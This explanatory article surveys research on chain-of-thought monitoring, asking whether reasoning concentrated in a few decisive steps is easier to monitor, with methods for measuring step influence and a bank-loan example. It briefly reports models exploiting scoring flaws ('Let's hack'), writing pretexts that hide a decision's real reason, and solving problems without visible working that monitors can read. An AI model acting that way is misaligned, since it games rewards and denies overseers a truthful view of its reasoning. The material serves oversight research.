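# Does concentrating a model's reasoning in a few decisive steps make it easier to monitor?

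## Reasoning steps, monitors and the question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. Most of this text reads like a person's rough notes. The model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a sum and revises its conclusions. Each sentence counts as one step. Older chat models wrote this way only when a user told them to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to do it. They mostly reward the final answer and don't grade the reasoning, so training does little directly to make the reasoning presentable.

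A monitor is a person, or more often a second AI model, that reads a model's chain of thought, and sometimes its actions and outputs, to detect a specified kind of behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this use of language models as common. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the response, swap in a safer action or pass the case to a person.

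In some chains of thought, one or two sentences settle the answer, while in others many sentences each have a small effect on it. It seems natural to expect models that reason in the first way to be easier to monitor, and perhaps to edit and steer. No known study tests this directly by varying how concentrated the reasoning is and measuring how well a monitor performs, so most of the evidence comes from work on related questions.

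### Why reasoning ends up in the text at all

The best-known argument for reading chains of thought is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities. The paper gives two reasons why the text might reveal what a model is doing.

One is necessity, because on hard enough tasks the model cannot reach the answer without writing. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and, for each token, pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result that forms in an upper layer can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A computation with more consecutive stages than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point, using it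 as working memory.

The other reason is models' propensity to write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their scoring. This habit is useful, but Korbak and colleagues think it may change if, for example, a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning or developers penalize long chains of thought.

The necessity argument guarantees only that some of the information passes through the text. People may not be able to understand that text, and it may leave out the incriminating information. Korbak and colleagues accept both points and call monitorability fragile. Heavier training on outcomes alone could pull the text away from ordinary English, and grading the reasoning directly could teach a model to write what graders like. New architectures could carry out long computations in internal numbers, without using text.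 Some dangerous actions may also take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as an extra layer of safety, not as a replacement for other methods. The argument also doesn't establish how influence is distributed among the sentences a model writes.

### What a monitor may have to find out

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A monitorability score applies only to a particular pair of model and monitor, because a better monitor can get more out of the same reasoning, and one model's reasoning can be harder to follow than another's. Guan and colleagues sort the possible questions into three types. A bank that lets a model decide loan applications can illustrate all three.

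The bank may want to know what influenced a decision. In an intervention evaluation, testers run the same application with and without the applicant's postcode, see whether refusals rise, and ask the monitor whether the notes show the postcode influencing the decision. This is difficult to score because the model might have refused anyway. Suppose it refuses in 20% of runs without the postcode and 80% with it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bound that applies here. At least (80 − 20)/80, or three quarters, of the refusals with the postcode happened because of it, but there is no way to tell which ones.

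The bank may instead want to know what process the model followed. OpenAI's process evaluations use problems with few valid routes to the answer, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took. The bank could similarly ask which of two permitted affordability formulas the model applied.

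The last type concerns a property of the output, such as whether the letter to the applicant is misleading. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a test of this kind in which the task lacks information the model needs. The monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer, and predicts whether the model will report that information is missing or falsely claim to have finished.

The same sentence can help answer one of these questions but not another. For example, "Debts exceed the limit, so refuse" is good evidence about process, but it doesn't show whether the postcode led the model to apply the limit so strictly.

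### Visible, faithful, localizable, monitorable

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people conflate when they assume from a readable trace that they understand the model and can catch it misbehaving.

| Property | What it asks | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Can an outsider read the reasoning? | The bank can open the model's notes. |
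| Faithful | Do the notes reflect the computation that produced the answer? | The notes blame debt, and debt did drive the refusal. |
| Localizable | Can researchers find a small part of the network that controls the behaviour? | Changing one internal feature switches the refusal off. |
| Monitorable | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour better than a simple baseline rule? | The monitor picks out the refusals that the postcode caused. |

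Faithfulness is the hardest of these to measure. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process to compare with the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a definition that researchers can at least approximate. They treat information as passing from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, and set three conditions. First, the chain should largely determine the answer, so that little uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ remains for someone who has read it. Second, given the chain, the prompt should add almost no information about the answer ($I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$). Third, the answer should depend causally on the chain, so that changing the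 chain changes the answer. (They call this third condition necessity, but it is weaker than necessity in Korbak's sense, since a model can use a chain that it could have done without.) None of the conditions implies the others. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer and the chain never mentions it, the second condition fails, however sensible the chain looks.

Fu and colleagues note that a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being faithful. If the bank's model writes "the manager wants this one refused" and then builds a pretext about debt, most of its notes misrepresent the reason for the decision, but the monitor can still find the real reason in the remark about the manager.

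In two studies by Li and colleagues, finding a compact internal site for an effect did not go with successful monitoring. In the first, models looked for security holes in code. Suppressing an internal direction tied to spotting a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This modest effect is some evidence that the stated reasoning had a causal role. A jury of three AI judges then graded the analyses with the correct answer in front of them. For one model, the jury got 42% of the grades exactly right, while a rule that always gave the most common grade would have got 53%. In one case, all three judges accepted a readable, coherent but technically wrong argument that stray null characters would overflow a memory buffer. In the second study, a false endorsement from a "Stanford professor" pulled models toward wrong answers. A monitor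 sorted all 22 cases correctly, although seven attempts to find a compact internal site for the effect failed. The monitor's perfect score is less impressive because a rule that looked only at the final answer would have matched it.

Localizability, which is easy to confuse with concentration, describes where in the network a behaviour is located rather than where in the text influence is concentrated. A single decisive sentence could come from a computation spread across the whole network.

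### One sentence, twenty leanings, or three sufficient reasons

A step's influence is how much its presence changes the probabilities of the model's final answers. Suppose the bank's model would refuse an application half the time on a first look, and it writes twenty sentences before deciding.

In the concentrated pattern, one of the twenty sentences is a decisive step. It reads "The applicant defaulted on a loan last year" and raises the chance of refusal from 50% to 95%. The other nineteen barely change that chance.

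In the diffuse pattern, no single sentence changes the chance of refusal much. The applicant changed jobs recently, has a short tenancy and paid a phone bill late. Each such remark adds about two percentage points, and after twenty of them the chance of refusal is 90%.

Influence is redundant when, for example, the notes cite last year's default, debts of four times the applicant's income and a forged payslip, and any one of these would have been enough for the model to refuse. The model still refuses if the default is deleted, so a test that deletes one sentence at a time would show small effects. It would show much the same for the diffuse notes, even though a person reading the two sets of notes would find them very different.

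### Why concentration might help

Concentrated reasoning may be easier to monitor mainly because a reviewer can focus on the decisive step. A chain of thought can run to hundreds of sentences, and if one of them settles the decision, a reviewer who checks it closely has checked most of what matters. A mention of the postcode there would be hard to miss. The diffuse notes have no such sentence. Each remark in them is a fair thing for a lender to consider, and any unfairness lies in the model having collected twenty remarks against this applicant when it would have collected ten against another. The reviewer may have to compare many applicants to see that. Concentrated reasoning also looks easier to correct, since the bank can replace one bad sentence and let the model continue from there.

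Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a single sentence often takes a model to its final answer and that later sentences change little.

The argument that concentrated reasoning is easier to monitor assumes that the reviewer can tell which sentence is decisive. A sentence's influence depends on what the model would have done without it. The written reasoning doesn't show this, so a reader has to judge from emphasis, position and words like "therefore".

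### Why it might not

Concentrating the reasoning also creates a single point of failure, so it helps a monitor only if the decisive step is clear. A monitor that detects any one mention of a forbidden consideration 30% of the time would catch at least one of ten mentions about 97% of the time, if each detection were independent. Real mentions are not independent, and slight leanings are harder to detect than outright statements, so this calculation overstates the advantage of spread-out reasoning.

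A decisive step may not be readable. Emmons and colleagues grade chains for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The five models they tested in 2025 averaged above 95% on both measures, for hard problems the models had solved. But the grades are for whole chains, and a chain that is mostly clear with an occasional unintelligible phrase still gets three points out of four. If a few steps have most of the influence on the output, that phrase could be in one of them.

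A readable step may also misdescribe what happened. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) follows a model through a problem about which of five runners had the greatest average speed. By the first step, the model's internal state already gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.97. The model then spent ten more steps correctly calculating the speeds and concluded with "Therefore". A reader would think those calculations decided the answer. In another example, the probability jumped from 0 to 1 at the sentence that stated the answer, one step after the inference itself. The paper cautions that its measure may detect readiness to write the answer rather than knowledge of the solution, so it remains unclear where the model decided.

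In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the position paper, Korbak replies that researchers overstate the case against faithfulness because they study too many tasks for which the model does not need its notes. That is a fair objection to the runners example, but it has less force for tasks that used to need notes and no longer do, and there are more of those now. In these tasks, the model may never write down the decisive step. AISI estimates the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would take to solve them. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes with no written working, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*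 (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

### Monitoring, editing and steering

The bank might want to use a decisive sentence to monitor the model, edit its reasoning or steer its decisions, and succeeding at one does not guarantee success at the others. To monitor the model, the bank only needs to read the sentence and judge it correctly. To edit the reasoning, it needs the answer to change when it replaces the sentence. That can fail even if the monitor was right, since the model may write the same reason again two lines later or refuse the application because of the forged payslip. Steering requires even more, because the bank would have to push decisions in a chosen direction across thousands of applications, including ones that nobody has read, and the decisive sentence may be different each time. A bias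 against certain applicants that is spread across many small judgements is hard to detect in any single set of notes, but one instruction that shifts each judgement a little might correct it more easily than it would overturn a firm rule about defaults.

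## Measuring how much each reasoning step matters

To find the decisive sentence in its model's notes, the bank has to compare what happens with and without it. For the comparison, the bank could stop the model just before the sentence and demand a decision, let the model write something else at that point and carry on, or delete the sentence and leave everything after it in place. Researchers have tried all three methods, and the methods don't always identify the same sentences.

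### Forcing an early answer

The simplest method needs only a finished chain of thought and a way to add text to it. The tester cuts the chain after each sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and looks for the sentence at which the answers change. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to the earlier *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues). Bogdan and colleagues added "Therefore, the final answer is" after each sentence and collected 100 answers at each cut. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the distance between the answers collected just before it and those collected just after it.

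The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and ten hard mathematics questions that the model answers correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. Each question had one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain, and the chains averaged 144 sentences. A single sentence can more easily change the answer when the model is right only some of the time, so the importance scores are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions.

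To reduce compute, Scalena and colleagues replaced the 100 answers with the model's single most likely answer at each cut and recorded the model's confidence in it. This let them process thousands of chains. They kept only chains in which the reasoning raised that confidence by at least 0.5. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) combines early answers with a small change to the numbers in a step, and checks whether the forced answer changes.

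Forced answers can miss the contribution of early steps. Suppose the right answer depends on a calculation that the model always performs, but only near the end. Every forced answer before then will be wrong, however good the earlier steps were, so those steps will seem to contribute nothing.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Bogdan and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ without the sentence and $Q(a)$ is its probability with the sentence, then

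$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The measure is the average drop in log probability that the sentence causes, taken over the answers the model gives without the sentence. It is zero if the sentence changes nothing, and it has no upper limit.

The bank's model has two answers. Without the sentence about last year's default, it refuses 50% of the time and approves 50% of the time. With the sentence, it refuses 95% of the time. The divergence is

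$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05}=-0.32+1.15=0.83.$$

A sentence that raises refusals from 50% to 95% scores 0.83 in KL divergence, mostly because it makes approvals ten times rarer. A remark about a late phone bill that raises refusals from 50% to 52% scores only 0.0008. The first shift is about 22 times the second in percentage points, but about 1,000 times the second in KL divergence. Small shifts score very little because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, but a small shift near certainty can score far more. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, scores 0.014. The score also doesn't show the direction of a shift, so a sentence that lowers refusals from 50% to 5% gets 0.83 too.

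These quirks can produce misleading results. Jia and colleagues used a KL measure of how far a model's answers shift when its whole reasoning chain is removed. Of two models whose faithfulness they had judged by an outside criterion, the more faithful one showed the smaller shift. They concluded that the measure is biased and relied mainly on a different one, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the input.

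### Letting the model rewrite the rest

Resampling avoids this limitation of forced answers by letting the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 complete continuations from just before it, where the model could write something else, and 100 from just after it. They call the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers the sentence's resampling importance.

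That number is hard to interpret if the model writes the same sentence again in most of the continuations, because the two sets then differ very little by construction. So they throw out continuations whose first sentence means much the same as the original. A small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they keep only replacements whose similarity to the original falls below 0.8, the median in their data. Writing $S_i$ for the original sentence, $T_i$ for the replacement, and $A_{S_i}$ and $A'_{S_i}$ for the final answers with and without the original, counterfactual importance is

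$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

The bank would be asking how the decision changes when the model says something different at this point, as opposed to nothing at all. (The model may still come back to the same idea two sentences later, a problem that later measures called resilience and counterfactual++ importance address.)

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, or some 30 million tokens if each continuation runs for half the length of an average chain. Bogdan and Macar suggest using resampling to produce correct labels, which can be used to train methods that need less compute and could work at the scale monitoring requires.

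Even 100 continuations are too few to detect small effects. When two estimates are near 50% and each is based on 100 samples, their difference has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Detecting a two-point difference with any confidence would take about 5,000 samples per estimate. The filter reduces the sample further, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain. This happens most with calculations, because the model has few sensible alternatives in the middle of a sum.

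Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that is easier to read. They sample 50 continuations from just before each step and 50 from just after it. The step's "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning, is the percentage of continuations from after the step that reach the model's original answer, minus the percentage from before it that do. The sign shows whether the step made that answer more or less likely, and the size is in percentage points. The measure doesn't filter out continuations from before the step that begin by repeating it.

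When Du and colleagues tested each step separately, noise produced many false alarms across the hundreds of steps in a chain. They therefore fitted a curve made of flat stretches and jumps to the whole chain, and called a step consequential if they were 95% confident that it moved the chance by more than ten points. Such a curve fits a steady climb badly and could make it look like a few jumps, so they checked for slopes within the flat stretches and found that the assumption of flatness held up in their data.

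Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set a similar cut-off for a different kind of influence. They study how facts in a prompt, such as a patient's sex, affect a diagnosis, and they count only effects above eight percentage points. Their reasons are partly statistical, and they also argue that a one-point effect may only have changed a decision that was already close. Both cut-offs are sensible, but neither test could count any of the twenty remarks in the bank's diffuse notes, which are worth two points each. The bank could still tell from the overall rise in refusals that something had happened, but not which remarks were responsible.

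### Why plans beat sums, or sums beat plans

The two main methods give different results for which kinds of sentence matter most. With forced answers, Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations shift the answers most. With counterfactual importance, planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty ranked highest, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"). Counterfactual importance showed the same pattern in a second, smaller model.

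For example, in one of their problems the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 5 × 4 = 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the first zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps in sentence 13, where the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead. It then calculates that the number is 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits.

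Sentence 13 is decisive under resampling because the model could easily have written something else, and three of the five alternatives that Bogdan and colleagues list led to the wrong answer. Forcing an answer right after this sentence doesn't reveal its importance, since the model has only proposed the conversion and still has all the arithmetic to do. The arithmetic changes the forced answers because it produces the needed number. Under resampling, the same arithmetic counts for little, since the model nearly always does the conversion once it has proposed it.

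The choice of method therefore affects which sentences a monitor should read. Suppose the bank's model writes "I should check for past defaults" and then "The applicant defaulted last year." Forced answers would rank the second sentence as more important, but resampling might well favor the first, because once the model checks, it will find the default. If the model checks mainly when the applicant has a certain postcode, the first sentence is the unfair step, though it looks like routine diligence. A reviewer who read only the second sentence would see a true and relevant fact and could miss the unfairness.

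The ranking of step types also varies between studies that use resampling. Du and colleagues sorted steps into much the same categories as Bogdan and colleagues, but used a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. When it ran in reasoning mode and got the answer right, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps that were most often consequential. When it got the answer wrong, the step that announced the final answer was consequential most often, whereas Bogdan and colleagues had found that such announcements had the lowest counterfactual importance of any category. The two studies used different measures as well as different models. Du and colleagues count how often a step passes a threshold, while Bogdan and colleagues average the size of the effect. Neither result alone is a good enough reason to tell a monitor to look for planning sentences.

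### Hiding or deleting a sentence

The two methods above measure a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads the model to write later. To see which sentences depend directly on which others, Bogdan and colleagues keep the text fixed and hide one sentence from the rest. A Transformer draws on earlier text through attention, so they block all attention to that sentence in every layer and rerun the model on the existing chain. They compare the model's predictions at each later token with its usual ones, then average the differences over each later sentence. Repeating this for each sentence produces a grid that shows how strongly each sentence depends on each earlier one. In the base-16 problem, the grid links sentence 12, where the model doubts its answer of 20, to the sentence where it finds the discrepancy and the one where it explains the mistake.

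Attention suppression requires access to the model's internals, and it hides part of the model's earlier reasoning from it, which never happens in normal use. Bogdan and colleagues checked the method against resampling, which they used to estimate how much each sentence changes the chance that a given later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears at all. They compared the two sets of results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of 20 chains. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34.

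Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. The correlations are reasonable evidence that both methods pick up something real. But a correlation of 0.20 is far too weak for one method to stand in for the other, since a link that ranks near the top of one grid could rank almost anywhere in the other.

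Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It splits the prompt, the chain and the answer into units, usually sentences, and deletes one at a time. After each deletion, the model reads the remaining text once, without writing anything, and the method records how probable each later unit has become. It then fits a linear model,

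$$\log P(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_{s}\alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s\text{ present}]+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau\text{ present}],$$

where $x_s$ are the units of the prompt, $y_\tau$ are the earlier units of the output, and each bracket equals 1 if the unit is there and 0 if it isn't. The coefficients are the importance scores. If the tester deletes only one unit at a time, a coefficient is simply the drop in the later unit's log-probability (per token) when the earlier unit disappears. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units, so a chain of 144 sentences needs roughly 150 passes in place of 14,400 continuations.

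Wei and colleagues test the scores by deleting the highest-ranked units together, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measuring how much less probable the later text becomes. On grade-school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger of two versions of Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-to-sentence method, depending on the model. Prompting a language model to read the chain and rank the units did far worse, reaching at best 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's score. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because methods score well by predicting the same quantity that AttriCoT measures. Still, the gap between AttriCoT and the prompted rankings is large enough to suggest that importance is hard to judge by reading.

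AttriCoT and attention suppression both leave the later text in place, which limits their use for finding decisive steps. If the tester deletes sentence 13 of the base-16 problem, the full decimal conversion remains in the text and the model can read off the answer as easily as before, so a plan that settled the outcome can look unimportant. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses redundant sentences. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that edits to single steps revealed little about their importance, and attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that single deletions and the linear model are simple, but a version that also deletes pairs of units improved the scores only slightly.

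### Putting a number on concentration

Once every step has a score, a tester can measure how unevenly the influence is spread. For example, suppose two chains each have ten steps whose scores sum to 1. In the first chain, one step scores 0.82 and the other nine score 0.02 each, while in the second, all ten score 0.10.

| Index | One step at 0.82, nine at 0.02 | Ten steps at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top step | 82% | 10% |
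| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0 |
| Effective number of steps | 1.5 | 10 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.38 | 1 |
| Largest score divided by second largest | 41 | 1 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference between the scores of two randomly chosen steps, divided by twice the average score. It is 0 when all steps score equally and approaches 1 when one step in a long chain has the entire score. The effective number of steps is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the first chain that is $1/(0.82^2+9\times0.02^2)=1/0.676$, or about 1.5, so the chain is about as concentrated as if one and a half equal steps had the entire score. Wei and colleagues use normalized entropy, which runs in the opposite direction to the Gini coefficient, from 0 for complete concentration to 1 for an even spread.

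Scalena and colleagues report a measure close to the last index in the table. In mathematics chains from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This ratio is easy to understand, but it can't distinguish a chain with one big step and nothing else from one that also has fifty moderate steps.

Padding raises the Gini coefficient but doesn't change the top share or the effective number. If the model pads the even chain with 90 sentences that don't affect the answer, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.9, although the original ten sentences still have equal influence. This makes the Gini coefficient a poor choice for comparing a terse model with a wordy one. The same effect helps explain some very high published values. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues,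 2026) reports an average Gini coefficient of 0.936 across six mathematics benchmarks. The paper measures where a small base model and a stronger reasoning model disagree about the next token, which is different from a step's influence on the answer. Two competent models would agree on most tokens in any text, and those tokens raise the coefficient just as padding does.

All the indices depend on where one step ends and the next begins. Splitting the decisive sentence into two clauses that score 0.41 each would halve the top share and double the effective number to 2.9. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, while Du and colleagues use blocks of text separated by blank lines, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

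The scale used to measure movement matters at least as much. Suppose eight remarks move the chance of refusal back and forth between 50% and 55%, and a ninth takes it from 50% to 95%. The ninth remark accounts for 53% of the total movement in percentage points, which makes the reasoning look moderately concentrated. It accounts for 95% in KL divergence, which makes the same reasoning look almost perfectly concentrated.

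Sampling noise has the opposite effect, making reasoning look less concentrated than it is. Two batches of 100 answers will differ a little by chance, and KL divergence counts any difference as positive, so a sentence with no influence will score about 0.01 on average. In a chain with one decisive sentence that scores 0.83 and 143 sentences with no influence, those 143 would together appear to contribute about 1.4. The decisive sentence's share would drop from 100% to just over a third. A tester would need to estimate this background level before trusting an index, for instance by comparing batches drawn from the same point.

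Influence scores also don't add up to the steps' combined effect. Suppose that noting a default and a high debt makes the bank's model more likely to refuse only when it has noted both. Removing either note might then lower refusals from 90% to 50%, so each scores 40 points, but removing both also lowers refusals by only 40 points. If either note were enough by itself, each would score zero, even though removing both would still lower refusals by 40 points. A step with an 82% share has 82% of the sum of the scores, but it isn't necessarily responsible for 82% of the decision.

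Finally, the tester has to compute the index for each chain and then average the results. If a hundred chains each jump to the answer at a different sentence, their average curve will climb smoothly, and the chains will look diffuse even though each one is very concentrated.

### Whether the measures can be trusted

A deeper objection is that tampering with a chain may change how the model uses it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger's CoT* with gpt-oss-20b on sums of two three-digit numbers. The model adds the hundreds, then the tens, then the units. The researchers changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next result followed the altered number. On average it did so 39% of the time, which would suggest that the model often ignores its own working.

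They then examined the second addition, where the next result followed the altered number only 21% of the time. They recorded the model's attention patterns on other, unaltered sums and forced the model to use those patterns while it read the altered chain. It then followed the altered number 73% of the time. With patterns recorded from other altered chains, it did so 15% of the time. The model seems to detect the mismatch and shift its attention away from the altered number. If so, the step normally matters a good deal, and editing it makes it look less important than it is.

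The task is narrow, and the model can do much of this arithmetic without written steps. Forcing an attention pattern is also unnatural and could make the model rely on a number more than it usually would. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of any method that alters a digit or deletes or hides a sentence. Resampling is less vulnerable to this problem because the model wrote every continuation itself, so there is no inserted error to detect.

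Resampling has a different limit. Like the postcode test, it can show that a sentence caused at least a certain share of the refusals, but not which refusals it caused. Bürger and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about sets of responses.

It's also difficult to check these measures against the truth, because nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats existing metrics as proxies. The nearest substitute is human judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tests eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, including early answers and the removal of steps, against human labels. Each score combines how many of the unfaithful chains a method finds with how often the chains it flags are in fact unfaithful, and 100 is perfect. For Meta's LLaMA 3.1 on logic questions,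 early answers scored 48.6 and removal scored 27.6, which is below the 35.4 for random guessing. In one of the comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, the order flipped, with removal at 44.4 and early answers at 10.7. It's hard to recommend either method for general use when their ranking depends this much on the model.

The best method for LLaMA 3.1 was a language model that read the chain and judged it, with a score of 77.7. This score may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the people who wrote the labels also worked from the text. A judge that reads as they do would agree with them even where both are wrong about the computation, while a method that responds to something the text doesn't show would lose points for it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) re-analyses a human-labelled benchmark and finds that metric-based detection fails on the chains where the model's answer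 is wrong, which are often the ones a monitor most needs to understand. The re-analysis first required working out what the labels meant, because the benchmark's documentation was inconsistent with its data on the four codes for faithfulness.

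## How concentrated influence is in reasoning models

Reasoning models often have decisive steps, at least when they solve mathematics problems. It's less clear whether a few steps usually account for most of the influence. That depends on the task, the model and how researchers measure influence.

### One decisive step, followed through a whole chain

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues print the transcript for a base-16 problem, so readers can compare its sentences with their measured influence. Sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal, has the highest counterfactual importance in the chain. Sentence 12 didn't make a right answer more likely, though a reviewer might well take it for the turning point, because it proposes checking whether a leading zero affects the count, the mistake behind the model's first answer of 20. In one alternative to sentence 13, the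 model followed up on this worry by writing the first digit as 0110 and still got the wrong answer. The two listed alternatives that led to the right answer both started converting the entire number.

The model finishes the conversion only in sentence 41, where it concludes that the answer is 19. It points out the conflict with 20, repeats the conversion, gets the same result and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. It expresses doubt about this for several more sentences. The continuations don't all reach the right answer until after sentence 73.

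The model took about thirty more sentences to settle on the right answer after first stating it. A monitor that has to explain why the model got the problem right needs sentence 13, but a test with forced answers would probably identify sentence 41.

One chain can't show how common this is. Bogdan and colleagues report average importance by sentence type across all 20 chains, but these averages don't show what share of the total influence comes from the top few sentences. The two types with high counterfactual importance, planning and uncertainty, make up 15.5% and 14.0% of all sentences. A reviewer who read only these would still have about 42 sentences to read in an average chain of 144.

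### Attention heads that focus on the same few sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of concentration inside the model. Each layer of a Transformer contains attention heads, components that each select earlier text to draw on. The researchers measured how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, leaving out its nearest neighbours, and found some heads whose attention concentrates on a few sentences, which they call receiver heads. Heads that did this on half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 most selective heads also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though heads picked at random reached 0.45.

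Receiver heads attend most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences. But self-checks have low counterfactual importance, so heavy attention isn't a reliable sign that a sentence changes the answer. The correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences under resampling is only 0.22. Position also distorts the scores, because attention is divided among fewer sentences early in a chain.

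To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they switched off receiver heads, and to 37% when they switched off mostly other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the gap was four points, well within the margin of error. The receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the model doesn't depend on a handful of them.

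Reasoning training may concentrate attention on fewer sentences. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same chains to Qwen-14B, the base model behind their reasoning model, and found that the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no such difference when they repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The base model was also processing text written by another model, which could by itself make its attention less focused.

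A related hint comes from addition problems. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared successive training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Blocking attention to statements about carrying a digit disturbed the later text more after preference training and reinforcement learning than after the initial fine-tuning. Blocking attention to restatements of the problem had little effect at any stage. The model thus became more sensitive to the steps that carry out the addition, but preference training raised this sensitivity without a comparable gain in accuracy.

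### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues have far more data on concentration. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) on two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They placed the commitment boundary at the sentence that most increased the model's confidence when it was forced to answer.

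In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains on MATH-500, the model's confidence is usually close to either its starting or its final level. Across 3,119 of these chains, the largest rise in confidence is typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between the starting and final levels in every chain analysed, for all three models.

They then tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. In AIME chains from gpt-oss-20b, they changed a random share of the numbers by one to five and forced the model to give a new answer.

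| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the model could recover more easily from changes to the later text. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later working to help it recover. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the intact working before it. The later text also has some influence, since changing half its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs. This may be because the later text often repeats the answer, and some of the changes would have altered those repetitions.

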